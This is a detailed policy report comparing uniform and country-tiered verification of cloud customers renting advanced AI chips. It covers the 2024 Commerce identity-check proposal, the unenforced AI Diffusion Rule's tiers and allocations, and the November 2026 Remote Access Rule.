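# Scaling cloud customer verification by the risk of the customer's country

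## Customer checks at cloud providers and the role of the customer's country

Cloud providers rent out servers in their data centers, which customers use over the internet. Cloud customer verification means establishing who a customer is, who owns or controls it and, where the rules require this, what it will use the computing power for. Banks have long done similar checks, known as "know your customer". Verification became more important for cloud providers when the United States began to restrict sales of the chips that train and run advanced AI models, because a company that cannot buy such a chip may still be able to rent one.

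A government can require cloud providers to run the same check on every foreign customer, or stricter checks on customers from countries it considers riskier. US officials have written rules of both kinds. Their latest rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, singles out customers by country.

### How renting works, and what a provider learns

To rent chips, a customer opens an account with a name, an email address and a means of payment, then chooses the type and number of chips and the region of the world they are in. The customer logs in to machines in that region, uploads code and data, runs the job and downloads the results. If the job trains an AI model, the result is a file of numbers that the customer can copy to any computer, while the chips stay where they are. Customers who need thousands of chips for months usually negotiate a contract instead, and some rent through a reseller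 that signs with the provider.

Cloud providers have a lot of information about their customers, though its quality varies. They know most about how much computing a customer uses, because they bill for it. But each provider sees only the use of its own machines, so a customer that splits its work among four providers looks smaller to each one than it is.

A cloud provider can easily check a company's registration certificate and compare its name with government lists of restricted parties, but a company formed last month to front for somebody else also has a genuine certificate. To find out who owns or controls the company, the provider relies on the customer's own declarations, commercial databases and company registers that differ a lot from country to country. Rules often define a beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a customer, by a minimum share such as 25%.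 A company with five partners who each own 20% would then have no beneficial owner to report, unless the rule also covers control by other means.

Payment and location give a provider clues about who is using its service. If a company not named in the contract pays the invoice, the provider has reason to ask why. Login addresses show roughly where a user is, though cheap software can make a user in one country appear to be in another. Even an accurate address can mislead, since an engineer in Singapore may work for a group run from Beijing. Providers usually do not read their customers' code and data, but they can see when several hundred linked chips have run at full capacity for six weeks, which looks like the training of a large model, and they can ask the customer about the purpose.

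Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) lists questions that the newest US rule raises, most of which require information beyond the name on the contract. They include three that a sign-up form does not answer: who ultimately benefits from the computing, where the customer's ultimate parent (the company at the top of its corporate group) has its headquarters, and whether an intermediary is renting on behalf of a restricted company.

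### Why a customer rents what it cannot buy

Most customers rent AI chips because each one costs tens of thousands of dollars to buy and a project may need it for only three months. Chinese companies have had a further reason. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and since November 2023 the restriction has also applied to sales to Chinese companies abroad. Those companies could still rent capacity in data centers outside China, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. BIS may also approve some chip sales to China, which since January 2026 have qualified for case-by-case review under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

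The amount of renting is harder to estimate. National Law Review (2026) reports that as US controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, well above what would be expected from their economies. It attributes much of this to data centers that served Chinese customers, but says some of the chips probably went on to China. That would be diversion, in which chips, or the use of them, reach a party that the rules bar from having them. Import rankings cannot be used to tell diversion from renting.

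Liza Tobin, a former China director at the US National Security Council, has described a "shadow trade" in remote access through Southeast Asia, according to CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia*. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle and Google. His remark is commentary, not a disclosed sales figure, but if he is right, the practice reached the largest American providers, not just obscure firms in the region.

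Lawyers and officials disagree about whether this was legal. CNA reports that it was not illegal before the new rule, and Tobin called it a grey area that was "technically legal". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now says that its 2023 rule always covered chips for a data center if its main remote user, with more than half of the computing power, was a Chinese company. Even on that reading, it seems a Chinese company could legally have rented a third of someone else's large data center, which would have given it the use of many chips.

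### Licences, the arms-embargoed group, TPP and "knowledge"

A licence is BIS's permission to export an item from the United States, reexport it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. A licence requirement is not a ban, because BIS can approve applications. Depending on the review policy, BIS may lean towards approval or denial, or judge the application case by case.

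The licence applies to the movement of chips, so it affects cloud providers indirectly. A company selling chips to a data center abroad must know whether the sale needs a licence, so it asks the data center about its customers. Chips in a data center inside the United States have not left the country, and National Law Review concludes that the November 2026 rule does not, by its terms, cover computing power rented there. That gap is sizeable if Patel's remark about Oracle and Google is accurate, though he did not say where the chips were.

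The most important country list in these rules is the arms-embargoed group, officially called Country Group D:5. BIS draws it from the State Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo, according to BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. "China" here includes Hong Kong, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes, and the chip rules add Macau separately.

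Nobody drew up this list with AI in mind. It includes Haiti and the Central African Republic, and it changes when weapons policy changes. The White House announced the end of the arms embargo on Cambodia in October 2025, and BIS (2026) therefore removed the country and its companies from the list the following February.

TPP, or total processing performance, is the regulators' measure of a chip's computing power:

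TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate, which makes up most of a neural network's computation, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The November 2026 rule applies above 12 million aggregate TPP, which National Law Review converts into 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s. As chips improve, fewer are needed to reach a fixed threshold. TPP also measures capacity, not how long the chips are used. By the formula alone, using 800 H100s for a single day would exceed the threshold, while using 700 for a year would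 not.

"Knowledge" has a broader meaning in export law than in ordinary speech. The definition quoted by NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a fact exists or will come to exist. Regulators may infer that awareness when a person deliberately avoids finding out, so a server maker gains nothing by not asking a data center who its customers are. The November rule is stricter still. According to Holland & Knight, if the data center declines to answer or cannot, BIS will presume that the seller had knowledge. In practice, the legal duty not to sell with knowledge therefore requires sellers to check.

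### The same check for everyone, or tiers

Uniform checking means that a provider applies the same verification to every foreign customer. The Commerce Department proposed this for US cloud providers in January 2024. Tiering means that a government groups countries by risk and makes verification or permission stricter for the riskier groups. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would have sorted all countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 uses shorter lists of countries.

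Uniform and tiered checking overlap. Uniform checking still has to distinguish domestic from foreign customers. A provider that wants to apply a strict check only to Chinese-owned customers must first ask every customer something to find out which ones are Chinese-owned. Tiering can let the provider check everyone else less thoroughly, but the risk of doing so depends on how easily a customer can lie in the first, shallow round.

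The first of four choices in designing a tiered system is which countries to list. A regulator can borrow a list made for another purpose, as with the arms-embargoed group, or write a new one. BIS wrote a new list for the diversion-risk countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add to it. CNA notes that the US government has not publicly explained in detail why each country is on the list.

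The system must also assign each customer a country. A company may be registered in one country, managed from another and owned by a parent in a third, with shareholders in several more. US chip rules go by where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this test covers subsidiaries wherever they operate. A Singapore company with a parent in Shenzhen therefore counts as Chinese. If the rules looked only at registration, the same company could change its country by registering elsewhere.

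The designer must also decide how listing a country affects customers from that country. It might mean one more document at sign-up, a report to the government, a licence requirement or outright refusal, so two systems with identical lists can treat the same customer very differently.

Finally, the effect of the listing depends on the amount of computing power above which it applies. Without a minimum, even a student who rents one chip for an afternoon faces the full checks, but if the minimum is high, a customer can split its orders to stay below it. Thresholds also differ in what they measure. According to National Law Review, BIS guidance of May 2025 pointed sellers towards data centers above 10 megawatts, a measure of the whole building's electricity, whereas the November 2026 threshold counts only the computing power that goes to companies from the arms-embargoed group and Macau.

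### Where the chips stand, who owns the data center, who rents

News reports about "restrictions on Malaysia" or "restrictions on China" can conflate three different countries. For example, a company headquartered in Singapore might own a data center in Johor, Malaysia, and rent 1,000 H100s there to the London subsidiary of a Beijing group. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the official text of the Remote Access Rule, gives each country a different role.

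| Which country | In the example | Its role in US chip rules |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | Malaysia | Shipping advanced chips to a diversion-risk country needs a licence |
| Headquarters of the data center's owner | Singapore | A US owner escapes that licence if the seller files reports; an owner from the arms-embargoed group needs a licence anywhere abroad |
| Headquarters of the renter's ultimate parent | China | Above 12 million aggregate TPP, chips for the data center need a licence, wherever abroad it stands |

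The two licence requirements apply independently. If an American company owned the Johor data center, or if the data center were in Germany, the requirement tied to Malaysia would no longer apply, but the one triggered by the Beijing group would. If a Malaysian university working for itself rented the chips in Johor, only the requirement tied to the data center's location would apply. That university could rent chips in Frankfurt without triggering either requirement, because Malaysia is listed as a risky place to ship chips, not as a country whose customers should not have them.

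Customer verification mainly concerns the renter. A building's location is visible and the owner signs the purchase order, but someone has to find out the renter's country. Often only the provider can do this, and it earns money from the customer.

### Timeline, 2021 to 2026

The 2021 US order and the 2024 proposal grew out of concern about foreign hackers using American servers, and they apply directly to cloud providers. The other US measures are export controls centered on chips.

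- January 2021: President Trump signs Executive Order 13984, which directs the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers.
- October 2023: BIS publishes the headquarters test for chips, which takes effect on 17 November under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).
- January 2024: The Commerce Department proposes that US cloud providers verify all their foreign customers.
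- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, with compliance due from 15 May.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and plans to rescind it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports.
- November 2026: The Remote Access Rule takes effect on the 19th and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

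## Checking every foreign customer the same way

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), never took effect. It is still a good example of uniform checking because it covers details as specific as card numbers and login times.

The identity checks were aimed mainly at foreign hackers, who rent American servers, attack from them and move to other servers before investigators can get the records. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not know who their customers are. The White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), better known as Executive Order 13984, therefore directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks and allowed it to restrict certain foreign users. AI became a concern later, when President Biden's Executive Order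 14110 of October 2023 added checks by foreign resellers and reports on foreign customers who train large models. A hacker can do damage from one cheap server, which is probably why the identity checks applied no matter how little computing a customer rented.

### Who would check whom

The proposal would have applied to US companies that rent out processing power, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It calls this "infrastructure as a service", or IaaS. It covered free trials and treated US resellers as providers. It excluded foreign subsidiaries of US providers, after commenters objected that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. A customer that signed with a provider's Irish subsidiary might therefore have avoided the check, unless the subsidiary counted as a foreign reseller of its parent's servers.

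US persons were citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. Everyone else was foreign. The provider had to use reasonable diligence to check anyone who claimed to be a US person. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the provider had nothing further to do.

A beneficial owner was an individual who owned or controlled at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it, whereas the chip rules depend on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. This difference matters for a Delaware subsidiary of a large Chinese company whose shares are spread among thousands of investors. The subsidiary is a US person and no individual owns 25% of it, so whether the provider had to verify it would depend on the meaning of "substantial control". The Department asked for comments on that meaning.

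### What the provider would do

Each provider would write an identification program and follow it. From every foreign customer it would collect at least:

- the full legal name, or every name under which a business trades;
- the address and the places from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet;
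- an email address and a telephone number;
- the IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) from which the customer logs in, with the date and time of each login.

The Department believed many providers already had most of this information. It left national identity numbers off the list because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome. It also left off the name of a company's ultimate parent and the purpose of the computing, both of which help a provider spot a customer that is secretly acting for someone else.

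The provider would then verify the customer and its beneficial owners before opening the account. It could use documents, other methods or both, and the Department did not specify which documents were acceptable. The provider would only have to form a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was, using procedures suited to its services and customer base. Customers from different countries would face the same legal requirement, but two providers could check the same customer differently. A provider could also choose to check customers from some countries more closely.

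A customer who failed the check would not automatically lose access. The program had to describe when the provider would refuse an account, allow restricted use while it kept trying to verify the customer, or close the account, and how a legitimate customer could resolve the problem. The provider would keep its records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

Foreign resellers would have had to run equivalent programs, and the American provider would have been responsible for them. The provider would have had to hand over a reseller's written program within ten days if the Department asked, take steps to close a reseller's account if it learned that the reseller was not complying, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem. The checks would have reached customers the provider never meets, but only as far as the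 provider could tell what its resellers were doing.

The provider would have to certify to the Department each year that it had reviewed and updated its program. It would also have to report how many foreign accounts it had been unable to verify, and when it would close each one if it remained unverified. The Department could order audits. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

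Under the proposal's AI provisions, a provider that knew a foreign customer was training, or could train, a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have 15 days to report it. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of computing operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's security practices. The customer would not need permission to train. The proposal gave no number for "large", which the Department planned to define later in separate notices. The provider's duty would be the same whether the customer was a French laboratory or a Chinese one.

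The Department could also exempt a provider from most of these duties if it ran an approved program for detecting abuse, in which staff watch for suspicious behavior and respond to it. Exempt providers would still have to report large training runs. In *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024), the Institute for Security and Technology pointed to the downsides of identity checks as a deterrent and saw potential in this alternative. It wanted the Department to specify the minimum contents of such a program and to give providers due process before revoking an exemption.

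### Special measures against a country

The proposal's "special measures" did allow different treatment by country. The Secretary of Commerce could prohibit or place conditions on accounts for foreign persons located in a particular country. The Secretary first needed reasonable grounds to conclude that a significant number of people there were using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or were reselling services that attackers used. The Secretary could also act against a single foreign person with a pattern of such conduct.

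Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would consult the State, Treasury, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. They would consider how much malicious activity came from the country, whether it had a treaty with the United States on sharing evidence, and what harm the measure would do to legitimate business and American providers. The Secretary would then publish the reasons in an unclassified determination.

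A standing tier list treats customers differently by country from the first day, even if nobody in a given country has done anything wrong. The proposal put no country on a list at the start. Commerce would have had to make a case against a country based on conduct, and the special measure would have lapsed after 365 days unless Commerce published an extension. In principle, an ally with careless resellers could have come under a special measure, while a rival with no record of misusing American servers would not have.

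This procedure is attractive to a government that does not want to rank its partners, but it would have been slow. The draft text gave providers at least 180 days before they had to apply a measure, although its preamble mentions 30 days. If the longer period applied, a measure that Commerce did not extend would have bound providers for at most 185 days. Hackers who change servers quickly would have had plenty of time to leave before a measure applied.

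Special measures would also have been a poor substitute for chip controls. Commerce could not restrict anyone just for training a powerful model, so it could not have singled out a Chinese laboratory with no link to cyberattacks. A measure against China as a whole could have covered that laboratory, but Commerce would first have needed evidence that a significant number of other people there were misusing American cloud services. Country measures also depended mainly on the customer's location. A ban on accounts for persons in China would not clearly cover a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, unless the subsidiary was acting for somebody in China.

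### What uniformity buys

The best argument for uniform checking is that a customer gains nothing by presenting itself as a company from a low-risk country. A Beijing group that rents through a new company in Singapore answers the same questions as it would in Beijing. Regulators also do not have to justify ranking one country below another, such as Portugal below Spain. Providers can use one form and one set of procedures, and do not have to rewrite them whenever the government changes its country list.

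When the Department asked for early views in September 2021, it received 21 comments. Most commenters who addressed the question supported verifying all prospective customers. Some doubted that verification would work, because they thought malicious users were savvy enough to avoid identity checks.

I would add a limitation that matters more for AI than for hacking: verification does not stop a customer who tells the truth.

 

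An openly Chinese company with genuine documents would pass the check and get an account, unless another rule barred it. The check produces a record that investigators can demand later, which is useful after a cyberattack, when they want to know who rented the server. The record is less useful against a company that has already trained a model and downloaded it, although the 15-day reports would have given officials some warning.

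### What it costs

Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) put the rule's cost to US companies at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the agency did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low figure assumes 25 providers, while the high figure adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not resell cloud services. The breakdown below spreads one-off costs over ten years at a 7% discount rate, which makes the low total slightly higher.

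| Yearly cost | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking new foreign accounts | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the written program | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Reports on resellers and AI training | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
| Annual certification | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Learning the rule, writing the program, instructing resellers | $41,208 | $5.6 million |
| Total | $276,633 | $171.7 million |

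The agency assumed that a manager who costs $118 an hour would spend about 20 minutes checking each new account, which comes to $39 per account. These checks make up 28% of the low estimate of total cost and 42% of the high one. Much of the rest is the cost of having a program, which a provider would pay even with few foreign customers.

The weakest assumption is probably the number of accounts. The agency allowed for 100 to 1,000 new foreign accounts per company per year, although it noted that four large providers dominate the market. At the agency's rate of about $39 per account, a provider that opened a million a year would spend $39 million, compared with $38,940 in the agency's high estimate. Software could do many of the checks for much less, so the true figure might be far lower. The agency counted only the cost of new accounts, though it wanted providers to collect information from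 existing customers too. It did not estimate the cost of lost business, and it could not estimate the benefits in dollars.

Almost all of this effort would go into checking customers who pose no threat. A student in Germany trying a server for an afternoon would have to be verified, as would a Brazilian shop renting one to host its website. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) describes the requirements as a threat to online free speech as well as to commerce. Commenters in 2021 also raised concerns about European privacy law. The Department replied that the information it wanted was either not protected by that law or covered by an exception.

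The formal proposal drew nearly 500 comments, Friedman reports in *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers*. BSA, a software trade association, asked the Department to focus on foreign ownership and reduce the cost to providers. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, raised security problems with the requirements.

Customers might also leave for providers outside the United States, which the proposal did not cover. When commenters made this argument in 2021, they were discussing the special measures, and they expected foreign customers to move because the US government might cut them off. Asking for a name and a card number seems less likely to drive away a large company that needs thousands of advanced chips. It could have more effect on someone renting an ordinary server, who can find a similar one elsewhere in minutes.

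### Checking by size

Three months before the proposal, Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, had suggested sparing small customers by checking only those whose total computing reached a threshold. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models at the time. In 2023, this would have covered only a handful of models, and their developers could afford the paperwork, since training GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million.

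Providers could apply such a threshold without looking at a customer's data, because they bill by the hour for each chip and can convert chip-hours into computing operations. Unlike aggregate TPP, the number of operations depends on how long the chips run. At the same rate of use, 700 H100s running for a year do about 320 times as much computing as 800 running for a day.

Above the threshold, providers would ask for more than under the Commerce proposal, including the names of directors and board members, identity numbers of beneficial owners and the general purpose of the computing. A customer's country would be one of several warning signs. For example, providers would report a customer to the government if its owners were based in a country of concern or its logins came from there. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access, partly because a provider can switch off a rented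 chip at any time, which isn't possible once a chip has been exported.

Egan and Heim recognized that customers might split a large project into pieces below the threshold, just as bank customers split transactions to avoid reports on sums above $10,000. Providers could share information to detect this, but antitrust law might hinder them. The threshold would also need regular review, because Egan and Heim expected the computing used for training to keep doubling every six to twelve months. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would therefore cover more and more developers.

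Their scheme would place almost no burden on low-risk customers, but it would miss the hacker with one cheap server, who was the reason for the 2021 order. The Commerce proposal would at least have asked that hacker for a name, though it would also have asked every other foreign customer.

### Status in late 2026

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. The proposal was still not law in May 2026, and there is no sign of a final rule since then. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was behind the training reports and the reseller checks, but his own 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, remained in place. *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, a 2025 White House message to Congress, still lists it among the amendments to the national emergency on cyberattacks. Commerce could therefore return to the identity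 checks, but it had expected to give providers up to a year to comply after publishing a final rule.

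## How the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers

A year after proposing the same check for every foreign cloud customer, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into tiers. The tiers governed exports of advanced AI chips and model weights (the file of numbers that training produces). They affected cloud customers only through conditions on the data centers that bought the chips. The rule, which BIS never enforced, is therefore a useful model for tiered customer verification but not an example of it.

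Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the rule as a compromise. It would let American technology spread abroad, including to Southeast Asia, where governments were investing heavily in data centers. But US officials also wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control over the ability to develop the most capable systems. Earlier controls had required a licence to export chips to named countries. BIS now required one for every destination, with exceptions.

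| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the largest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies | No licence, once the buyer has signed a certification | No licence, if the storage is secure |
| Middle | Every country not in the other two tiers | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a limit | Presumption of denial, except for companies from the first tier |
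| Last | The arms-embargoed group and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The 18 allies were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. To get the full benefit, a company and its ultimate parent also both had to be headquartered in first-tier countries, so the Munich subsidiary of a Singapore group would not have qualified.

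The controls on weights applied to "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights, if they were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would take 29,000 H100s roughly 100 days to do that much work if each sustained 400 trillion operations a second, about 40% of its peak on 16-bit numbers. BIS exempted closed models weaker than the best model anyone could download, because no one would have a reason to steal them.

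### Why Spain and not Portugal

BIS stated two criteria for the first tier. The government had to have measures in place against the diversion of advanced technologies, and the country needed an "ecosystem" that would enable and encourage firms to use advanced AI for the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States. Both criteria are sensible, but BIS set no threshold for either and the rule contains no assessment of any individual country, so an excluded government could not tell which criterion it had failed.

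Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier, and the exclusion of Portugal and Poland is hard to explain by the criterion on diversion. The EU's regulation on exports of sensitive goods binds them just as it binds Spain and Germany. Each member state does its own licensing and enforcement, so Polish or Portuguese enforcement may have been weaker, but BIS did not say so. A truck can carry chips from Germany to Poland without passing through customs, so the rule relied on the German buyer's promise not to transfer them to a company outside the tier.

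The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests some likely reasons in *The AI Diffusion Framework*. It suspects that Washington applied an unofficial second filter, wanting partners whose export controls and enforcement mirrored its own. It also thinks the United States saw several close partners in Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe as diversion risks, which could explain why Singapore and Poland were left out of the first tier. For Switzerland it points to neutrality, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Ireland is also neutral and was in the first tier. Israel's exclusion is even harder to explain, because it has a strong AI industry and close security ties with Washington, so one would expect it to do well on at least the "ecosystem" criterion.

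The list also departed from BIS's earlier judgments. Export regulations already let a group of close partners, Country Group A:5, receive many sensitive goods on easier terms. That group included Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Taiwan was in A:6, a group with fewer privileges, alongside Israel and Singapore. The Diffusion Rule put Taiwan in the first tier and the other five in the middle. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, which is a good reason to favor it but not one of the two BIS gave.

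The middle tier held every country not placed in the other two, and it was very mixed. CSIS notes that it included Israel, Switzerland and Singapore as well as Yemen. A provider that used these tiers to decide how closely to check its customers would learn almost nothing about a customer from its country's place in the middle tier.

### What each tier could buy

A first-tier buyer signed one certification and could then order any number of chips. The seller had to send the certification to BIS only if the buyer's chips totaled 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

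Buyers in the middle tier could get chips through several routes, each with its own limit. The H100 figures below use the TPP of 15,832 per chip given earlier.

| Route | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Who shared the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 26.9 million a year | About 1,700 | One corporate group |
| Licences under the national allocation | 790 million for 2025–2027 | About 50,000 | All licensed buyers in the country |
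| The same, with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | About 100,000 | All licensed buyers in the country |
| Approval as a national operator | From 633 million in early 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000 to 320,000 | One operator in one country |

The small-order allowance was for universities, hospitals and ordinary companies. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were of this size. These orders needed no licence and did not count against the country's allocation, although the seller had to notify BIS. According to the regulatory text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the allowance belonged to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a group could not multiply it by creating subsidiaries. But unrelated companies each had their own allowance.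 If thirty of them had each used one year's allowance, together they would have imported more computing power than the country's whole allocation for three years.

For larger orders, BIS would presume approval until a country reached its allocation and would then deny further applications. Every country in the tier had the same allocation, so India's was no larger than Iceland's. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licences generally lapsed after a year. These two rules would probably have stopped buyers from reserving chips they did not yet need.

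BIS wanted these limits to let middle-tier countries develop any model short of the frontier. But at the rate assumed above, 50,000 H100s in a single cluster could reach 10^26 operations in about two months. The allocation would have held a country back mainly because its buyers had to share it and because the frontier kept moving. To illustrate the moving frontier, CSIS calculates that the same allocation equals about 22,000 B200s or 13,000 of the newer GB300s. The total computing power is the same, but it is a shrinking fraction of what a leading developer uses.

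Data center operators could get one of two kinds of advance approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as a "validated end user." Chips for operators with either kind did not count against the country's allocation, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

Companies from the first tier could seek universal approval, a single approval to build data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed group and Macau. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the first tier, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A Canadian operator with a million H100s could therefore have placed 250,000 in the middle tier, spread over at least four countries, with at most 70,000 in Malaysia. Under the same type of approval, a Canadian operator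 with 10,000 H100s could have placed only 700 in Malaysia.

CSIS cites industry data showing that more than 75% of AI data center capacity was already in first-tier countries, and over half in the United States. The percentages roughly matched the existing industry. They would have hurt companies that planned to grow quickly in one country, such as Oracle, whose $6.5 billion of planned investment in Malaysia would likely have exceeded the 7% limit.

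Companies from either of the upper two tiers could apply for national approval, but each approval covered only one country. By 2027, one approved operator could have had more than six times the computing power in the national allocation. BIS set the quarterly limits to keep an operator about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

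Companies from the last tier could not use the small-order allowance or either kind of approval, even for a data center abroad. The rule kept the existing policy towards them. Sellers could still send China some weaker chips not meant for data centers after giving BIS 25 days' notice.

### What data centers had to know about their customers

An approved operator had to check its own customers to fulfil its duties to BIS. It needed BIS's permission to rent out servers for training a closed model with more than 10^26 operations for a company headquartered outside the first tier. This restriction covered training such a model "in whole or in part", so splitting the job among several operators did not avoid it. Customers could still rent servers to run finished models, or to adapt an existing model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training.

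The operator also had to make sure that its chips did not support military or intelligence bodies from the arms-embargoed group, or uses such as censorship and unlawful surveillance. It had to monitor its users continuously, tell BIS if it broke any of the conditions, and keep records for five years. National operators also had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when they applied, and an updated list of current customers every six months. They had to explain how they would prove the chips were still in the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to reach nearby secure servers.

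In its certification, a first-tier buyer without any operator approval made a similar promise about training. The certification for small orders in the middle tier included only the general promise not to pass the chips to banned users or uses, and didn't cover training by customers. This gap seems defensible, because a data center with 1,700 H100s would have needed almost five years to reach 10^26 operations. But several such data centers working for one customer would have needed much less time, and the rule gave their owners no particular reason to find out about each other.

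The rule sorted countries into three tiers for chips, but its limit on training divided customers into only two classes. A laboratory from the first tier could rent servers to train a model of any size. A laboratory from either of the other tiers, whether in Poland or Beijing, needed permission to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Below that number, this limit did not apply, though other export controls still did. The White House said the aim was to keep countries of concern from training advanced systems while still allowing ordinary uses, "from telecommunications to banking".

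BIS keeps a numbered list of "red flags", facts that should make an exporter stop and ask questions. Number 28 concerned cloud providers inside the United States that help train a closed model above the threshold for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, outside the first tier. BIS especially had in mind American subsidiaries of foreign companies. If the California subsidiary of a Polish company trains such a model on rented servers, the chips never leave the country, but the subsidiary may export the weights by sending them to Warsaw.

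The provider should then ask the customer whether it intends to export the model. If the customer says yes, the provider has to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. If the customer exports the weights without a licence, BIS may treat the provider as having aided the violation. This is the closest the rule came to tiered verification, because the provider asks the question only of some customers, depending on their parent company and the size of the job. Most customers are never asked. The check is weak because the customer supplies the answer and the provider has to decide whether to believe it.

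### How a country could move up

A middle-tier government could double its country's allocation by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. BIS would then add the country to a separate list, which was empty when the rule came out. The White House said that such agreements would align the country with American efforts on export controls, technology security and clean energy. Clean energy has no obvious connection with diversion, which suggests that the US government also saw the allocations as bargaining tools.

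An exporter that wanted to exceed an allocation could start the process by naming the foreign officials whom BIS should contact. The text is unclear about whether an operator could get national approval without an agreement between governments. One paragraph makes the agreement a condition, while another says only that the United States may seek one. CSIS reads the rule as strongly encouraging an agreement.

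Even with assurances, a country stayed in the middle tier. The rule described no procedure for joining the first tier, so a country could move up only if BIS amended the list of allies. BIS planned to review the allocations every year with the State, Defense and Energy departments, but it did not commit to reviewing the list. CSIS recommended clear requirements for "graduation" to the first tier or, failing that, an intermediate tier with larger allocations and faster approvals for countries that agreed to tighten their enforcement.

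The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has ranked countries for much longer. It publishes a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous. Banks around the world check customers from listed countries more closely, roughly as cloud providers would with a tier list.

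Evaluators, mostly officials from other countries, judge each country against 40 published recommendations and rate how well its system works in 11 areas. In the Task Force's fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2014, a country faced a closer review if it did not meet, or met only in part, 20 or more recommendations, or if it received a low rating in at least six of the 11 areas. It then normally had a year to improve before the Task Force decided whether to list it. A listed country works through an action plan, and inspectors visit to confirm the reforms before it comes off the list. Turkey joined the grey list in October 2021 and left it in June 2024.

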